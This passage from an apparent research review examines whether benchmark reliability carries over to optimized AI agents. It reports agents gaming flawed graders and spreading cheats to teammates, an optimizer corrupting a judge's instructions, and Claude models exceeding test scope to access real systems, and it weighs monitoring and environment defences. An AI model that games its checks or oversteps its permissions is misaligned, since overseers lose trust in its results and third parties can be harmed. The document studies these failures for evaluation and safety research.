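In Vaid's teams, the flawed grader passed the first cheat, and its label then encouraged others. A developer who tested the same model on its own would have measured a low rate of cheating and had no warning of what happened in a group. In the benchmark record, by contrast, a published image classifier's performance did not depend on what other classifiers had done.

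The experiments make cheating look more common than it would be in ordinary work, because no honest program could pass. Most of them also used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, though the other OpenAI models and two open models showed the same effect to different degrees. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The effect faded when the context changed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

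Honest agents could also slow the spread of cheating by warning their teammates. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from a teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But the cheat had no "accepted" label in these cases. When the record labeled it "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

### How much optimization an exploit takes

In their survey, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that exploitation escalates with optimization pressure. They suggest that models first pick up surface habits such as long or flattering answers, then learn to fabricate reasoning, then to manipulate the judge, and finally to tamper with the tests or tools around them. This hypothesis fits the studies that follow a model through training, in which exploits appeared or increased as training went on.

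But none of those studies measures how the true score changes over a long training run of a leading model, as Gao and colleagues did for small models and learned rewards. In other cases, systems exploited the grader after very little optimization. Wahi's optimizer destroyed the judge's instructions by rewriting a prompt, without changing any model's parameters. One sentence about how the tests worked made nearly half of Vaid's agents that worked alone cheat.

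Whether an agent exploits the grader seems to depend at least as much on how hard the exploit is compared with the honest solution as on the amount of training. Unlike ImageNet classifiers, agents can often pass more easily by exploiting the grader than by doing the task, so even mild optimization can find the exploit.

### The case that these failures are manageable

Defenders of transfer can point out that exploits are often visible in an agent's reasoning. Among models that show their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit episodes, usually that the exploit was a sensible way to save time. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch many of these cases, provided that developers do not repeat Google's accident, but it would miss the 28% with no explicit rationale.

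Ordinary post-training can also keep the rate of grader exploitation low. Thaman's zero rates for the two Claude 4.5 models and Vaid's result for Claude Opus 5.5 show that reinforcement learning does not always lead a model to exploit a flawed grader. The rate may still rise on harder tasks, as it did for the Claude 4.5 models.

The most direct remedy is to make the environment harder to exploit. Thaman restricted which files the agents could read, protected the grading code, randomized intermediate results and checked each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). These are standard precautions, and the unprotected version resembled common practice, so many developers could probably reduce exploits by a similar amount.

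The 0.8% figure depends on rules that detect known kinds of exploit. Thaman read 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but with a sample of that size, as many as about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one. The rules are themselves a grader, and a new kind of exploit could pass both the tests and the rules. Thaman expects diminishing returns from such fixes as models find subtler exploits.

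Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. This technique does not require knowing the flaw in advance. Vaid's faulty tests work the same way. Unlike ordinary fresh tasks, such cases can reveal an agent that exploits the grader, but only if the agent does not recognize and avoid them.

Defenders can also point out that little harm has occurred so far, although there has been some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

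Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This is reassuring about intrusions of this kind, but Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, so it would not have found an agent that exploited its tests without showing such signs. An earlier and much smaller search had also missed one of the four incidents.

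These agents exceeded their permissions while pursuing an assigned target, which is related to exploiting a grader but not the same thing. The incidents still make it harder to assume that such failures affect only test scores.

Limited harm is reassuring about future systems only if the reasons for it will last. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely as of July 2026. The reviewers, who work at the AI evaluation organization METR, gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review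 but did neither.

Developers are working to remove that limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

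More capable models do not necessarily exploit their graders more often. If Thaman is right that agents cheat when honest work is too difficult, a better model should cheat less on any given task. But developers give better models harder tasks, whose results are harder to check. The same exploit can also do more damage when the agent is more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods in Anthropic's report would detect a higher level of risk.

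## How many independent checks there are and how long they stay valid

Critics who doubt that the benchmark results transfer argue that strongly optimized systems have fewer independent checks than the old benchmarks had. Whether they are right depends on the kind of error being checked for. Fresh examples, which are often easy to get, reveal a sampling gap, where a system does better on the test examples than on others like them. Revealing a proxy gap, where the grader's scores differ from the quality they are meant to measure, requires a grader that does not repeat the first one's mistakes, and using one can be slow and expensive.

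### What the old benchmarks had

Kaggle's private test sets and the rebuilt ImageNet needed only more labels of the same kind as the original test. These labels were easy to get, because almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a dog.

Judging a long answer from a language model takes much more work. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), human annotation is slow and expensive, and annotators disagree, so results are hard to reproduce when developers evaluate a model continually during training. Developers therefore leave much of the judging to other language models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes these judges as widely used both to evaluate answers and to supply the reward in training.

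A second judge with the same flaws as the first is a poor check on it. Suppose the judge used in training wrongly approves one in ten bad answers, and the policy learns to write only bad answers that this judge approves. A second judge with identical mistakes would accept all of them, while one that makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate would reject about nine in ten.

Real judges fall between these extremes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several systematic errors, including sensitivity to prompt wording and answer position. Wahi used judges from only one model family, but notes that other studies report errors in the same directions across families. The overlap is incomplete, since the Qwen and Llama reward models in Wang, Du and colleagues' experiment had different weaknesses. A judge from a different family is probably a better check than a copy of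 the training judge, but developers cannot assume it is independent.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

Developers can correct a judge's errors statistically by comparing some of its verdicts with human labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) studies how much human labeling this can save. According to Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

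A developer with 500 human labels and unlimited verdicts from a judge would then, at best, know the model's score about as precisely as with 1,000 human labels, which would narrow the margin of error by about 29%. Dorner and colleagues found smaller gains in their experiments.

The limit applies to the leading models, which critics worry about most. Hardt adds that model judges are biased in their own favor, and that researchers are running out of ways to test models that are more capable than their human evaluators. Buying more human labels would not solve this last problem.

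### One ranking or many

Developers can make a test set less valid by reusing it, even if every label is correct. Researchers may have slowed this on the old benchmarks by responding only to clear improvements on the best score, as the Ladder algorithm does. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail when a benchmark has several criteria.

Suppose a benchmark tests mathematics and translation. Model A has an error rate of 10% on mathematics and 90% on translation, model B has 40% on both, and model C has 90% on mathematics and 10% on translation. If the two tasks count equally, B is the best, and it stays the best when C arrives. If users can choose their own weights, A is the best for those who need only mathematics, and C for those who need only translation. Each model sets a record under some weighting when it arrives, so each can reveal something about the hidden questions.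 The number of models that can take the lead in this way, each by a clear margin, can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

Allouah and Duchi ask how large a hidden test set must be for a leaderboard to keep reporting the best score accurately after *k* submissions, for any weighting of the criteria a user requests. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required size grows like log *k*, but once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log *k*, it grows like √*k*.

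| Submissions (*k*) | ln *k* | √*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

Only the growth in these numbers is meaningful. They are not test-set sizes, because the rates leave out constants that depend on the accuracy required. Going from 100 submissions to a million triples the required size at the slower rate and multiplies it by 100 at the faster one.

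Both rates also assume the best possible leaderboard design. A leaderboard that publishes every exact score can do worse, because it would need a test set that grows in proportion to *k* to resist the boosting attack described earlier. Publishing less does not necessarily improve on the √*k* rate, which still applies if the leaderboard gives no scores and only names a model that is approximately the best.

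### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

To test whether this weakness exists outside the theory, Allouah and Duchi attacked saved copies of four benchmarks. For each one, they chose two language models that tend to fail on different questions. They built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of the two models according to a random rule. After submitting the routers, they combined those that received favorable feedback into a final router by majority vote. They used 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the other three.

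The comparison is between two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the leaderboard reports a router's overall score only if that score is a new record. With multi-task feedback, it reports a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission scored at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

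| Benchmark | False winners, single-score feedback | False winners, multi-task feedback |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every apparent win was false. Single-score feedback produced far fewer false winners on HELM Lite but still produced many on the other three benchmarks. Requiring a clear margin for each new report reduced the false-winner rate. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point lowered it to 8.4% with single-score feedback and 66.8% with multi-task feedback. Larger margins also hide real improvements.

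Allouah and Duchi built these routers to exploit the test, but leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the same problem. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons influenced later models and testing whether the gains hold on fresh questions. Their result is a reason not to extend the Ladder explanation from ImageNet to benchmarks with many tasks, but it does not show that the current leaders of those benchmarks are false winners.

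### When rankings depend on irrelevant models

Hardt warns that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era do not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares such a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that every reasonable way of combining the tasks' rankings has defects.

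For example, a benchmark might order models by their average rank on five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then a weaker model, C, is added. It comes last on the three tasks that A wins, but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead even though neither model has changed.

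In experiments on 18 benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the overall ranking depends more on irrelevant changes of this kind when the tasks disagree more about which models are best. This instability makes a change at the top of the leaderboard weaker evidence that one model is better than another. The instability is not overfitting, and adding test questions would not remove it.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

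Commercial leaderboards show how developers behave when a high rank is worth money. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants and could choose to publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

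Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

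*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator LMArena, disputes the size of the effect. It objects that the gains of up to 100 points simulated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. (The paper also reports these gains inconsistently, as 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another.) LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the inflation disappears as new votes come in.

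LMArena is right that fresh votes remove this kind of inflation, because it comes from sampling. Until then, even 11 points could move a model up a few places, since four models fitted into the 17 points between the identical copies. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allowed companies to test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release.

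Companies that test many models also collect many of the visitors' questions, an advantage that fresh votes do not remove. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. If the gain does carry over to human votes, new visitors with similar questions would keep rewarding it, leaving a proxy gap between a model's Arena score and its general quality.

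### Contamination and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A test can also lose its independence without anyone consulting the leaderboard. Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, which may include test questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

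ImageNet researchers mostly knew what their models had trained on, but outsiders usually don't know what a language model has trained on. Hardt compares a contaminated model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific examples before the test. This makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show how well a model would do without that training.

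The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Three experts had reviewed each task. In each task, the model receives a problem report from an open-source project and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. Companies soon began quoting their results when they released new models.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. In another case, a task's tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning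 which software release had introduced that parameter.

The other reason is bad grading. At least six engineers checked each of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved reliably, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws. These roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task did not describe. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, and a model would have to pass some of the flawed tasks to score above 84%. Gains beyond that point could easily come from remembering the tasks instead of programming better.

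Both sides can cite this case. A developer found the problems, published them and replaced the test, which fits the defenders' view that people notice and fix failures. But the benchmark lasted only 18 months, despite careful preparation, while ImageNet supported progress for nearly a decade. The audit alone took more than 800 expert reviews. The original reviewers had also missed the flawed tests, which were there from the start.

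OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. For the longer term, it favors tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. It calls this approach expensive but increasingly necessary.

### Hiding and refreshing the test

Private tests make contamination less likely but don't rule it out. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, an evaluator has to send the company every question, and the company could store them. Truong and colleagues also point to conflicts of interest when an evaluator sells consulting or access to the companies it ranks. They recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does, as the makers of the American SAT do.

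Secrecy can also change what developers aim for. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models a developer that wants a high score and an evaluator that wants the model to be good at everything society needs. The developer has no reason to work on anything beyond the test if the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks. But if the evaluator draws tasks at random from a secret collection, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might come up, possibly including tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

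This advantage fades as the developer learns which tasks tend to appear. Under favorable assumptions about the developer's initial beliefs, the upper limit on the resulting loss is proportional to *m*/(*m* + *F*), where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *F* is the total number of relevant tasks. With 1,000 relevant tasks and 10 revealed in each round, this fraction is 9% after 10 rounds and 50% after 100.

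Drawing new tasks from the same collection does not reverse the loss, because the developer has learned what the collection is like. To reverse it, the evaluator has to add the kinds of task that were missing. Regularly refreshing the questions, as LiveBench does, therefore deals with memorized questions and false winners but does not by itself correct a test that covers the wrong things.

### Certifying each improvement

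Evaluators can also keep the same test set and limit what the optimizer learns from it. If users could rank models by only one criterion at a time, Allouah and Duchi's √*k* rate would not apply until there were about as many criteria as submissions. But users who care about a combination of criteria would have no reliable ranking.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a method for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, a language model proposes several modifications. REUSE compares each modified system with the current one on a fixed test set and returns to the language model only which modification it accepted, if any. A false promotion is an accepted modification that does not improve the expected score on fresh examples.

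If each round had *K* candidates and *p* of the first *t* − 1 rounds ended in a promotion, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* possible histories of which candidates were promoted and when. Here C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the *p* successful rounds. The next candidates can depend on the test set only through this history, so REUSE divides a total error allowance, such as 5%, among all the candidates in all the possible histories. This keeps the chance of even one false promotion in the whole run below 5%.

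For tasks that a system either passes or fails, REUSE compares the old and new systems only on the tasks where their results differ. It accepts the new system if that system wins too many of these tasks for luck to be a plausible explanation. The standard becomes stricter as the number of possible histories grows. Suppose there are eight candidates per round and the two systems differ on 10% of 2,000 tasks. By Sun and colleagues' approximate formula, the smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect is about 2.7 percentage points in the first round and about 6 points in round 100, after three promotions. With 10,000 tasks, the two figures are about 1.2 and 2.7 points. The test set never becomes invalid, but small improvements gradually become harder to detect.

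In the experiment, a small language model spent 200 rounds modifying a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Sun and colleagues ran each acceptance rule 30 times and measured true improvement on 50,000 held-out examples.

| Acceptance rule | False promotions, 2,000 test examples | True gain, 2,000 examples | True gain, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest scorer | 19% | 7.04 points | 7.19 points |
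| Keep a population of high scorers | 20.7% | 6.72 points | 6.85 points |
| Test each candidate separately at the 5% level | 2% | 6.45 points | 7.23 points |
| Divide a 5% allowance equally among all candidates | 0% | 2.35 points | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0% | 7.02 points | 7.19 points |

REUSE eliminated false promotions without reducing the final gain. The equal division also eliminated them, but it rejected most of the real improvements on the small test set. REUSE probably did better because it allows more error in the early rounds, when large improvements are still available.

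The results also support those who argue that the benign findings transfer. Accepting the highest scorer led to 75 false promotions over 30 runs, yet the final systems were as good as those from REUSE. The reused test set overstated the final gain by less than half a point under every rule. In this setting, false promotions mostly just wasted steps. They would matter more where a single bad modification could do lasting damage.

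The guarantee requires the test set to be a random sample from the tasks that matter, drawn independently of everything that shaped the system, so a contaminated benchmark does not qualify. It also requires that the language model proposing the modifications receive no information about the test set except the decisions. This condition fails if an agent can open the test files, or if a developer reads the scores and adjusts the prompt.

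A modification can include new parameters, so developers could also use REUSE to choose between versions of a model trained on a reward, provided they keep the test tasks out of training. But REUSE certifies improvement on the measure, not on the goal. In the earlier customer-database example, an agent that learns to delete more often would score higher even on fresh tasks, and REUSE would correctly certify the increase. Sun and colleagues leave controlling further measures, such as safety and cost, to future work.
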